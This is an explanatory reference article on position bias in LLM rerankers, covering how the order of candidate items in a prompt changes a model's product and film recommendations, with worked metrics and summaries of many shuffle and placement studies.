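# Position bias in LLM rerankers: how the order of retrieved items shapes AI recommendations

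## How does an AI system turn a catalogue into a short list of recommendations?

Many recommenders and shopping assistants work in two stages. A fast search system, the retriever, picks tens of items from a catalogue and puts them in order. A large language model (LLM), acting as a reranker, then reads those items and ranks them again. Users see only the first few items of this second ranking. The LLM has position bias if its ranking changes when the same items appear in a different order in its prompt. A product's sales or a film's audience then depend partly on where the retriever listed it.

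### From the catalogue to the cut-off

Suppose somebody types "a good camera" into the assistant of a shop that sells 40,000 products. Reading every description for each query would take a language model too long and cost too much, so the retriever scores the products first. BM25, an old formula that is still a standard baseline, scores a product by the words it shares with the query. An embedding model turns the query and each description into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the retriever looks for the descriptions whose numbers are closest to the query's. *Memory-Aware Multi-Agent Architecture with LLM-based Orchestration for Conversational Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that combines word matching with embeddings and passes only the retrieved items to its LLM reranker. LightGCN, a common choice in recommendation research, learns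 from records of which users interacted with which items and uses no text.

The retriever keeps the K items with the highest scores and drops the rest. K varies a good deal. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) used lists of 15, 25 and 50 items. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) mostly used 100 for short texts and 20 for long ones. According to *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), a small K is practical because it leaves time for a slow model and lets a company add the reranker to its existing search infrastructure.

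An item ranked below the top K never reaches the prompt, so no reranker can recover it. On two of Gruber's test sets, where finding the right document takes reasoning as well as word matching, the top 100 from BM25 held a relevant document for only 18 to 20% of the queries. Every reranker must score zero on the rest. The choice of retriever also matters. On the same 400 German queries, one embedding model put 37% of the relevant documents in the top 20 and another put 71%. For a small camera maker, the cut-off may well be a bigger loss than anything that happens afterwards. This loss is separate from that of a late-listed item, which is in the candidate list but near its end.

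At the end of the process, the user sees a handful of products. OpenAI explains in *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page current in December 2026, that ChatGPT considers product data such as price and description, other third-party content, and responses the model generated before it looked at any new search results. The company warns that "not all available products will necessarily be shown". The page does not describe the order in which the model reads the products.

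### A set becomes a sequence

If K = 5, we can call the remaining cameras A, B, C, D and E. For the shopper's question, they are an unordered set to compare, but a language model reads them as a sequence of text, so one of them has to come first.

The prompts are simple. The one in *SimRec* (2026), a system that learns to recommend products from simulated dialogues, consists of a short instruction, the candidates, the customer's query, and a request to list all the item identifiers in order of relevance. In *Prompt-Based LLMs for Position Bias-Aware Reranking in Personalized Recommendations*, Islam and Faruk (2025) gave GPT-4o a user's age, gender, occupation and film history, then the candidates, and asked for all the identifiers, separated by commas. Neither prompt specifies what, if anything, the order of the candidates means.

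Five cameras can stand in 120 different orders, and 25 candidates in about 1.6 × 10²⁵. Every one of those prompts contains the same facts about the same products. Bito and colleagues conclude that a coherent reranker should depend on the user and on the contents of the candidates, and on nothing else. In symbols, if H is what the system knows about the user, C the candidate list and π any reshuffling of it, an order-invariant reranker f satisfies

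f(H, π(C)) = f(H, C).

Sorting by price gives the same result whatever order the items arrive in, except for ties, but a language model that reads the whole list is not guaranteed to do so. In a working system, the input order is usually the retriever's own ranking, best first, so it carries some information about relevance.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise ranking

The order of the candidates can influence a reranker only if it reads more than one candidate at a time, and some rerankers read them one by one.

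In pointwise ranking, the system prompts the model with "Is this relevant to the query?" once per camera and sorts the cameras by the probability of "yes". The calls can run in parallel, and a camera's position in the list cannot affect its score. Input order matters only for breaking ties. However, the model never compares two cameras directly. Its scores also have to be calibrated, so that a 0.8 in one call means the same as a 0.8 in another. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman et al., 2023) argues that language models find this very hard.

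An alternative is pairwise ranking, in which the model picks the better of two candidates, then compares them again in the opposite order. A candidate earns a point for every other candidate it beats both times and half a point for each pair where the two answers conflict. This directly addresses the effect of order, but the number of model calls grows with the square of the list's length unless a sorting algorithm decides which pairs to skip.

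In listwise ranking the model reads all the candidates together and returns the whole order. That takes a single call if the list fits.

| Format | What the model reads in one call | Calls for 5 candidates | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The query and one candidate | 5 | 100 |
| Pairwise (every pair, both orders) | The query and two candidates | 20 | 9,900 |
| Listwise | The query and the whole list | 1 | 1, or 9 in overlapping windows of 20 |

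One hybrid approach, setwise ranking, has the model pick the best of a few candidates and repeats this until the top places are full. *MemRerank* (2026) uses a setwise model for personalised product ranking because it is efficient.

Listwise ranking by prompt dates from the spring of 2023, when *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* introduced a method called RankGPT. The researchers numbered the passages, put them into the prompt and asked for an answer of the form "[2] > [3] > [1]". They chose this approach partly because GPT-4 could write out a list but did not provide the probabilities that existing pointwise methods needed. Xueguang Ma and colleagues proposed much the same method at about the same time. On a standard set of web searches, RankGPT with GPT-4 raised nDCG, a quality score defined in the next part, from 50.6 to 75.6 out of 100.

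Writing out a long ranked list is difficult for a model because every identifier has to appear exactly once. In *SPD*, a paper from Meta, Laftchiev, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked the 2025 open model Qwen3-32B to rank 50 items. On average it named between 21 and 27 of them, depending on the dataset, and it finished the list in about 1% of cases. The software then appended the missing items in input order, and these made up roughly half of each final ranking. Filling in lists this way can make a model appear to follow its input order more closely than it does.

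By late 2026 all these formats are in use. Companies such as Cohere and Voyage AI sell dedicated rerankers, and many models of that type read one candidate at a time. "Decision models", available since September 2026, write no text and return only probabilities. They can answer either one yes/no question per candidate or one multiple-choice question about the whole list. In November 2026 Gruber compared 22 decision-model setups with nine dedicated rerankers. The best pointwise setup (one question per candidate), which used Perplexity Decider v1.2, tied with Cohere Rerank 4 Pro and Voyage Rerank 3 at 0.540, and the best multiple-choice setup reached 0.538. When quality is that close, builders tend to choose by cost. On short passages, asking one question about the whole list cost $0.20 per 1,000 queries, compared with $0.40 for asking a hundred separate questions per query, but on long documents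 the saving nearly vanished. Gruber tested document search, not shopping, but product listings are mostly short too, so builders of shopping tools have a reason to choose the multiple-choice format, in which the order of items can matter.

Recommendation systems also use both pointwise and listwise rerankers. The reranker in *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* is pointwise, and it improved rankings in a live test with users. Laftchiev and colleagues used a small listwise model that orders a whole slate of candidates in 28 milliseconds. According to *Re³Rank* (2026), other recent listwise rerankers write out a chain of reasoning before they give the order. A chat assistant or shopping agent that reads a page of search results and then names three products is, in effect, also doing listwise ranking.

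### Two measures and a worked example

Suppose the assistant ranks the five cameras twice, and the only difference is the order of the candidate list. Human judges have graded each camera from 0 (useless for this shopper) to 3 (excellent).

| Place | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (grade 3) | A (grade 1) |
| 2 | A (grade 1) | B (grade 3) |
| 3 | D (grade 2) | C (grade 0) |
| 4 | C (grade 0) | E (grade 0) |
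| 5 | E (grade 0) | D (grade 2) |

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings match. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The five cameras form ten pairs. The two runs order three of them differently (A and B, C and D, and D and E) and the other seven the same way, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Bito and colleagues reshuffle each candidate list 20 times and report the average tau between the resulting rankings.

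The other measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), needs the grades. Each item contributes its grade divided by log₂(place + 1), so a good camera counts in full at the top and for less further down:

- First run: 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 2/2 = 4.63
- Second run: 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 2/2.585 = 3.67
- Best possible order (B, D, A, then the rest): 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76

Dividing by the best possible total gives 0.97 for the first run and 0.77 for the second. Papers usually report nDCG@10, which counts only the first ten places, and some multiply the result by 100.

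A reordering can change tau without changing nDCG. If the second run had only swapped C and E, tau would have dropped to 0.8 while nDCG stayed at 0.97, because both cameras have grade 0. A study that reports only nDCG can therefore miss a lot of reshuffling among items that the judges graded alike. That reshuffling may be harmless to a shopper, but it can decide which of two sellers with equally good cameras makes the sale.

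Sellers care about exposure, the share of cases in which an item reaches the few places that a user sees. If the screen has room for three cameras, D appears after the first run but not the second, although it is the second-best of the five. Bito and colleagues test for this effect by shuffling the candidates many times and recording, for each input position, how often the item there ends up in the top k. If order makes no difference, the rate for every position should be k/K, where k is the number of places and K is the number of candidates. That is 60% for three places and five cameras, or 20% for five places and 25 candidates. A rate well above or below k/K means that the position is increasing or reducing exposure.

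### Three biases that look alike

The effect of candidate order on the model is easy to confuse with two other effects, one involving users' clicks and the other the order of the user's history in the prompt. Recommendation researchers used "position bias" before language models to describe users' tendency to click items at the top of a list more often, whether or not they are the most relevant. This happens after the ranking is finished, so shuffling the model's prompt does not correct it. It can still affect later rankings, because retrievers often learn from clicks. A camera listed first last month may score higher this month because its position brought it more clicks. Islam and Faruk address both users' and the model's position bias in one paper. They asked GPT-4o to allow for how films had originally appeared to the user, and in a separate test they shuffled the user's film history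 in the prompt, but neither is the same as shuffling the candidates.

Popularity bias is the tendency to favour items that are already well known or often bought, wherever they appear in the list. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) reports position and popularity effects as separate findings about LLM recommendations, and shuffling the list distinguishes the two. If the camera from the famous brand comes out on top in all 120 orders, the cause is its fame or its quality, not its place in the list. If it wins only when it is listed first, the cause is position bias.

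In a live shop, a retriever trained on purchases lists the bestsellers first, so a model that favours early positions would produce the same results as one that favours famous brands. Telling them apart requires an experiment that keeps the items fixed and changes only their order.

Tests of small open models have found position bias against both early and late items in the candidate list, although the common worry about two-stage recommenders is that late items go unseen. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, tested rerankers built for text passages and found that passages towards the end were less likely to move up to the top. Bito and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B rank films and found that early positions got less exposure than later ones. The open question is therefore how far the ranking changes when the same items arrive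 in a different order, and which positions are recommended at a rate above or below k/K.

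## How much does the ranking change when only the input order changes?

In tests of unmodified open models on films and books, reordering a list of 25 or 30 candidates reversed the order of 15% to just over 25% of item pairs in the final ranking. Average ranking quality often hardly changes when this happens. Tests of commercial systems from 2026 also found changes, and the size of the effect varies a lot between systems.

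### Shuffling and reversing the list

In the basic experiment, a researcher keeps the user's history, the candidates and the instructions fixed, changes only the order of the candidates in the prompt, and compares the resulting rankings. This experiment needs no human grades.

Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, ran this experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using films from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings, and books from Amazon. To build a list of K candidates, they sorted the catalogue by popularity, cut it into K equal bins and drew one item at random from each. They found a user who had rated at least three of these items and told the model which other items that user liked. In the reversal test, the model ranked a shuffled list and then the same list in reverse order. In the shuffle test, it ranked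 the list in several random orders.

| Dataset | Candidates | Tau, list and its reverse | Tau, random orders | Pairs swapped by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 10 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 16.5% |
| MovieLens | 20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 22.5% |
| MovieLens | 30 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 26.5% |
| Amazon Books | 10 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 22.5% |
| Amazon Books | 20 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 26% |
| Amazon Books | 30 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 26.5% |

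The last column is the share of pairs that swap order. It equals (1 − tau)/2, since tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to measure instability. This share is 0% for identical rankings, 50% on average for unrelated ones and 100% for a complete reversal. Thirty films form 435 pairs, so a tau of 0.47 means about 115 pairs swapped.

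Rankings of longer lists were less stable, although on Amazon Books nearly all of the drop in stability came between 10 and 20 items. Stability also varied widely between users, with standard deviations of around 0.2, so some users' rankings hardly changed while others changed far more than the averages in the table. Film popularity made little difference. The reversal tau stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 whether the ten films came only from the most popular fifth of the catalogue, only from the middle or only from the least popular half.

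These reversals started from a random list. Reversing a retriever's ranking is a different experiment, because it also moves the most promising items to the end. *ResRank* (2026) reports such a test of the text-passage reranker it introduces. Reversing the BM25 order lowered the reranker's average score on BEIR, a collection of search tests, by more than 6 points, and a random order gave a score between the two.

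The tau between Llama 3.3 70B's input and output orders was only 0.16 to 0.27, so the model did not simply copy its input, which would have given a tau of 1. For ten items, the measured values are close to chance, since the tau between two unrelated orders of ten items differs from 0 by about 0.2 on average. A simple preference for the earlier item of each pair cannot explain all the swaps. With 30 films, that rule would have produced a tau of about 0.26, but the measured value was 0.16. Some of the swaps must have had another cause, possibly chance.

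### Separating order from chance

A language model usually writes by choosing each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore produce different rankings. Unless a shuffle test accounts for this random variation, the changes it attributes to input order will include it.

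The 2025 study sampled its rankings at a nonzero temperature, so its figures include some random variation. In a side experiment, Bito and colleagues alternated popular and unpopular films in a fixed pattern, so the model got the same prompt each time. The average tau between its rankings was 0.90, which means sampling alone swapped about 5% of the pairs, compared with 14.5% for shuffled lists of ten films. Roughly a third of the instability in the short lists may therefore have been noise. The study has no such control for 20 or 30 items.

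The same three researchers removed the problem in their 2026 study of 20 random orders per query. They gave each candidate a marker in the prompt and sorted the candidates by the probability the model assigned to each marker, instead of having the model write out a ranking. With this method, the same prompt always gives the same ranking and no item can go missing, so any difference between two rankings comes from the order of the candidates.

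### Three measures of consistency

Bito and colleagues summarise the 20 rankings for each query in three numbers. An imaginary reranker helps show how these work. It would rank three films X, Y, Z on their merits, but it moves whichever film comes last in the prompt up one place, unless that film already ranks first.

| Order in the prompt | Ranking returned |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y |
| X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z |
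| Y, X, Z | X, Z, Y |
| Y, Z, X | X, Y, Z |
| Z, X, Y | Y, X, Z |
| Z, Y, X | X, Y, Z |

Pairwise instability measures how much the winner of a pair depends on the two items' positions in the prompt. The researchers divide the list into regions, such as head, middle and tail. For each combination of regions, they calculate how often one item beats the other, then subtract the lowest rate from the highest. In the example, each region is a single place. X always beats Y except when Y comes last, so this pair scores 1 − 0 = 1. Y and Z also score 1, because Z beats Y only when Z comes last. X always beats Z, so that pair scores 0. The average over the three pairs is 0.67.

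Global inconsistency is the share of pairwise results that contradict the single best-fitting ranking, which here is X, Y, Z. Y beats X in two of the six outputs, Z beats Y in two, and Z never beats X, so global inconsistency is (2/6 + 2/6 + 0)/3 = 0.22.

Output agreement is the average tau between the outputs, which is 0.29 here.

The study applied these measures to three small open models, which ranked the top 25 candidates from LightGCN without any extra training or correction:

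| Model | Dataset | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Output agreement (tau) | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MovieLens | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Amazon Books | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | MovieLens | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | Amazon Books | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MovieLens | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 21% |
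| Qwen2.5-7B | Amazon Books | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 19% |

Even without sampling noise, results from two random orders of the same 25 items disagreed on 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs. The models were still far from random, since a single ranking for each query could account for 86 to 90% of the pairwise results on average.

The pairwise instability scores look more alarming than they should. Three regions give nine combinations, so 20 random orders provide only about two observations per combination. One unusual ranking can push a pair's score to 0.5 or even 1. The measure is useful for comparing models on the same data, but a score of 0.48 does not mean that 48% of the pairs swap.

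These small models seem steadier than Llama 3.3 70B, whose rankings from different random input orders had a tau of 0.49 to 0.59 for lists of 20 and 30 items. The comparison puts the larger model at a disadvantage, because its figures include sampling noise and its lists were built differently.

A stable ranking is not necessarily a good one. Of the three models tested on Amazon Books, Llama-3.2-3B was the most consistent but had the lowest hit rate (the share of queries for which a book the user later chose ranked in the top five). Qwen2.5-7B was the least consistent and had the highest hit rate. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), by the same team, found that fine-tuning models for listwise ranking produced the best rankings on both datasets, but those rankings still changed with the order of the candidates.

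### How often can a reordering lift an item into the top five?

Counts of swapped pairs treat all places alike, although users see only the first few.

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (*Ranked by Position*, 2026) measured how often reordering alone can bring an item into the top five. They fine-tuned eight open models as rerankers and tested them on lists of 25 films, books or fashion products. From each of 300 lists, they picked one item that counted as irrelevant and had the model rank the list from 50 random input orders. The statistic includes an item if its average rank across all 50 orders is outside the top five but at least one order puts it inside.

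For their main model, Llama-3.2-3B, this happened to 12% of the items on MovieLens, 30% on Amazon Fashion and 48% on Amazon Books. The highest rate was 57%, for Qwen3-8B on Amazon Books. The Qwen3 family comes in several sizes, which makes it possible to check whether larger models do better:

| Model | MovieLens | Amazon Fashion | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13% | 35% | 50% |
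| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 23% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 39% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 27% | 48% |

The effect does not fall steadily with size. With 300 items per cell, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points on MovieLens and 6 on Amazon Books, so many of the differences between sizes may be chance. The gap between the datasets is much too large to be chance. The Amazon data are sparser, and the researchers suggest that position matters more when the model has less information, but they did not test this.

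The statistic is useful for auditing a reranker, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user sees a misplaced item, because it is the best result out of 50 orders and grows with the number of orders tried. For Llama-3.2-3B on MovieLens, it was 2.3% with one order, 6.7% with five and 12% with 50. "Irrelevant" here means only that the dataset contains no later rating or purchase of the item by that user, who might have liked it anyway.

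Across the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the top-five statistic had a correlation of −0.97 with the ordinary tau between shuffled runs, so an auditor may need only tau. For Llama-3.2-3B, tau was 0.85 on MovieLens, 0.66 on Amazon Fashion and 0.56 on Amazon Books. A builder can get a good idea of a system's exposure problem by shuffling a sample of lists and averaging tau.

Comparing rankings from different input orders can show how stable a system is overall, but it is much less reliable for a single query. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B rank lists of 20 items in eight orders, with sampling switched off. The difference between the rankings from two orders was a poor predictor of the differences among rankings from four other orders, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.28 depending on the model and dataset. The correlation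 rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the original two orders were added to the other four, but this is partly because the same rankings then counted in both measurements. A shop that runs each query in two orders and treats agreement as proof of a stable ranking would often be wrong.

### Tests on larger and newer models

Most of the models covered so far are small or date from 2025 or earlier. In *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, Lyu and Xia (2026) tested how input order affects recommendations from two commercial decision models, TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI Decisions, which used GPT-6 Luna. Each model ranked 20 films or TV titles for each of about 950 Amazon customers, including the title the customer chose next. The models ranked each list three times, with the titles presented in a different order each time.

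Switching from one input order to another moved the chosen title into or out of the top ten in 26.8% of cases with Jev and 34.9% with OpenAI Decisions. Two unrelated rankings would give 50%, since ten of the 20 candidates always make the top ten. The outcomes stayed stable when the researchers repeated identical prompts, so sampling noise does not explain the changes. The average nDCG@10 did not change significantly with the order, because the title moved up for some customers and down for others, and these changes cancelled out.

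With 200 candidates, the same rate dropped to 4.8% for Jev and 7.5% for OpenAI Decisions. This drop is weak evidence of improvement because the chosen title rarely reached the top ten in any order. Among customers whose chosen title reached the top ten at least once, only 20% (Jev) and 6% (OpenAI Decisions) got the same nDCG@10 in all three orders.

An average can therefore make a reranker look steadier than it is, which matters for reading Gruber's results on document search. On SciFact, a test with scientific claims and up to 100 passages per query, the multiple-choice setups ran once with the passages in BM25 order and once with a random order:

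| Decision model | nDCG@10, BM25 order | nDCG@10, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |

Shuffling did not lower GPT-6 Luna's average, although Lyu and Xia found that the same model moved individual titles in and out of the top ten. The other models' losses may come from position bias, from losing the information in the BM25 ranking, or from both. The losses also depend on the length of the list. In a pilot with only 20 passages per query, shuffling changed the result of each of three models by at most 0.016.

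Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, also found that order matters more in long lists. They tested ten decision models on quiz questions, web tasks and the sorting of customer requests into categories, and counted how many answers were right in every order they tried. By this measure, OpenAI Decisions kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the method, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so an answer had to be right in 151 orders for the longer list and only four for the shorter one.

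Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 ranked passages well, but decisions based on its scores still changed with the input order. Frohmann and colleagues had it grade search passages in groups of 20 and shuffled each pool of candidates ten times. It had the highest average ranking quality in their comparison. But when they kept only the passages above a fixed score, just 71% of the passages selected under either of two orders were selected under both. In a separate question-answering test, a second model read the five top-ranked passages, and its answer changed in 9.4% of comparisons between orders. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's candidate pairs had tied scores. When the software left tied passages in their input order, the answer changed in 20% of comparisons, so some of the order dependence in a finished product can come from how its software sorts ties.

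The broadest test of large models, *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), covers question answering with text and images. It tested 18 models in May 2026, giving them each question with its evidence or answer options in six different orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, but at least one order changed its answer on 13.4% of the questions. The rate was 17% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 62% for the smallest open model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B. Some of these changes are noise that would occur without reordering, even at temperature 0. On a set of medical images, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of the questions when the order stayed the same and on 10% when it changed.

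More capable models were clearly steadier on the quiz questions, but Zhang and colleagues found no such trend among their recommenders. This may be because a quiz question has one right answer, which a better model is more likely to be sure of, while several films can suit a user about equally well, so even a very capable model has little reason to rank one above another. Running a shuffle test on the strongest general-purpose models would help to settle this. Lyu and Xia's shuffle test covered only Jev and OpenAI Decisions, not GPT-6 Sol, which gave the best recommendations in all 12 of their quality comparisons.

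## Which places in the list lose?

The place that loses varies by system. Several passage rerankers and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked a good item lower when it came late in the candidate list, which fits the common claim that the end of the list loses. But Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, gave early items less exposure than later ones. A version fine-tuned by another team favoured items a little below the top over the first and last items.

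### Moving one item through the list

To find out which places lose, a researcher can move one item through every position in the prompt, from first to last, and record its final rank each time. The user, the instructions and the order of the other candidates stay fixed. Suppose camera D, one of five, finishes 2nd, 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th as it moves from the first position to the fifth. Its best input position is the second and its worst is the fifth, with a difference of three places in its final rank.

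Position bias is hard to detect from a single list, so researchers average the final rank for each input position over many lists. Plotting these averages gives a position curve, which is flat if no position has an advantage.

The exposure test from the first part of this reference shuffles the whole list instead and counts how often the item in each input position ends up in the top few places. It needs fewer model calls because every run provides data on all the candidates, whereas a full placement test on 300 lists of 25 items takes 7,500 runs. Placement tests also usually move the correct answer, while the exposure test averages over all the candidates, good and bad.

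Both tests measure averages, so a flat curve does not prove that a reranker ignores the order. A correction method that Bito and colleagues tried on Llama-3.2-3B made exposure more even across the list, but the rankings from different random orders agreed little, with an average tau of only 0.12. Individual films moved a lot between rankings, and their gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average for each place.

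### Tests in which late items lose

Yupeng Hou and colleagues ran an early test of language models as recommenders. According to Du and Liu (2026) in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, the models were more likely to select a relevant item when it appeared early in the prompt, and much less likely to select the same item when it appeared at the end.

The most detailed evidence comes from document search. For each of a set of web searches, Qiao and colleagues took a retriever's top 20 passages and moved the relevant passage to each place from 1 to 20. They tested three fine-tuned rerankers from 2023 and 2024: RankZephyr, First and ListT5. All three did worse when the relevant passage came late, even though RankZephyr was trained on shuffled lists to prevent this.

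The advantage of an early place seems to extend only to the first three or four positions. Qiao and colleagues also built their own reranker, DebiasFirst, whose performance varies little with the position of the relevant passage. It did worse than RankZephyr when that passage was in the first three places, and worse than First and ListT5 when it was in the first four. Further down, DebiasFirst did better than all three.

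In ordinary use this bias does little harm on average, because a good retriever seldom puts the best passage last. When Qiao and colleagues shuffled the retriever's lists, average nDCG@10 over ten test collections fell by 1.8 points out of 100 for First, 1.3 for RankZephyr and 0.3 for ListT5. *ResRank*'s poor result on reversed lists fits the same pattern, since reversing a list moves most of the relevant passages to the end.

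Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for product recommendations in *Reasoning to Rank*. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a large model from January 2025 that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They gave it the histories of Amazon customers who had bought musical instruments, with 20 candidates for each customer, including one the customer had actually chosen. They put that item at place 1, 10 or 20 and left the other candidates unchanged. The model ranked the item clearly higher when it was at place 1 than when it was at place 10 or 20.

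So DeepSeek-R1 showed position bias even with a long chain of reasoning. But the test covered only three places, too few to show how the bias changes down the list. It would have missed a peak at the third or fifth place, for instance, and it can't show where between the first and tenth places the loss begins.

Du and Liu found an even steeper drop in ChatGLM3-6B, a small model, used without extra training. They took job postings and résumés from a recruitment platform, gave the model 15 résumés of which one matched the job, and moved the match through all 15 places. The model did well when the match came first, but its performance then fell sharply and recovered only slightly at the last place.

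This model, however, could barely do the task. Du and Liu scored it by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the matching résumé's final rank. It scored 0.228 on their main test, compared with an expected 0.221 for a random ranking of 15 résumés. A model that gets so little from the résumés' content has little besides their order to go on, so its curve is a poor guide to how a capable reranker behaves.

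### Tests in which early items lose

Two studies of film recommendations found a disadvantage at the top of the list. Both used Llama-3.2-3B and films from MovieLens.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model as a reranker and moved one item that counted as irrelevant through all 25 input positions. The item did best in the early-middle part of the list and worse at the top and towards the end. The gap between the best and worst positions was 3.09 ranks on average. It was wider on the Amazon data, at 4.12 ranks for fashion and 6.62 for books.

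A gap of three ranks is large compared with what a seller could gain by editing a description. In a side experiment on films, moving an item to a favourable position improved its rank by 1.86 places on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description improved it by 0.33. The edit was crude, and a more skilful rewrite might have helped more.

Bito and colleagues ran the exposure test on the model without fine-tuning, using lists of 15, 25 and 50 films. At all three lengths, films in early positions reached the top five less often than films in later ones. They had shuffled the lists, so the early films were no worse on average than the later ones.

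In a live system, a reranker like this would disadvantage the items the retriever ranked highest and favour those listed late. The usual concern about two-stage recommenders is the opposite.

### "Lost in the middle"

A third pattern is named after *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle. Papers on reranking often cite this result, although finding an answer in one document is a different task from putting 20 documents in order.

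Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. They used 20 documents, put the right one at place 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. Most models still did better when the document was near either end, but the differences had become small. In English, the gap between the best and worst places was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The 2.1-point gap is about ten questions out of 500, which could be chance.

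The curves of DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 became flatter still when the researchers switched on "thinking" mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias. That is hard to reconcile with the test of DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length. The results may differ because Li and colleagues placed the right document among 19 randomly chosen ones, where it stood out, whereas many of the 20 musical instruments could have suited the customer. DeepSeek-R1 is also an older model, and neither study tested whether its age or the task matters more.

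One ranking test found something close to the 2023 pattern. Du and Liu moved the matching résumé through the list and found that GLM-4-Plus, a commercial model with over 100 billion parameters, did better when the résumé was at either end than when it was in the middle. GLM-4-Plus was far more accurate than ChatGLM3-6B, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.778 on the main test, so a model can be good at the task and still be clearly affected by position.

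### The place or the letter?

Candidates in a prompt usually carry labels, such as A, B, C or 1, 2, 3, so that the model can refer to them briefly. The first item is almost always labelled A or 1, so a model biased towards the letter A will seem to favour the first place. An ordinary shuffle test cannot distinguish the two biases, because the software attaches the labels after shuffling.

Du and Liu separated the effect of an item's position from the effect of its letter label. They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B on lists of résumés and first tested it with the labels in alphabetical order. The model did well when the matching résumé came first. They then shuffled the letters but left the match where it was, and first place became a weak position. They conclude that the earlier advantage came mainly from the letter A.

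Some of the weakness at the first place may be a reaction to an unfamiliar prompt. In a further test, the researchers put the match at each place in turn and gave it one of six letters. A worked best at the first place, D at the fourth and G at the seventh. The model had apparently learned to expect each letter at its usual place, and shuffling the letters breaks that link as well as removing the advantage of A. The test lists were also longer than those the model was trained on, with 15 résumés instead of four.

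Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, measured built-in preferences by replacing every passage in the list with the same meaningless text and recording the probability the model gave to each list number. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. The researchers then subtracted any excess from the model's scores on real passages. This raised the average nDCG@10 of Qwen3-0.6B on web searches from 49.9 to 54.9 out of 100, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 66.0 to 66.2. This suggests that a preference unrelated to the passages was making the smallest model's rankings substantially worse. The method does not show whether that preference is for the number or for the place in the list, because number 1 always came first.

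Changing the labels does not always remove the effect. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model chose the best of a few images for each of 300 prompts. The researchers replaced the letter labels with two-character codes unrelated to the order. The model still chose the first image 51.8% of the time, when an even spread would have been 27.8%, so position itself affected its choices.

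### Newer models choosing from short lists

Several tests from 2026 cover more recent models, but in these tests the model chooses one option instead of ranking a long list. Their results conflict.

In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two software tools with equally neutral descriptions. The OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude picked it in only 21%, strongly preferring the second. A seller who pays to be listed first would gain with most of these models and lose with Claude. Differences in content can override these preferences. When one of five listings contained a lot of sales language, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose that tool every time, regardless of its position.

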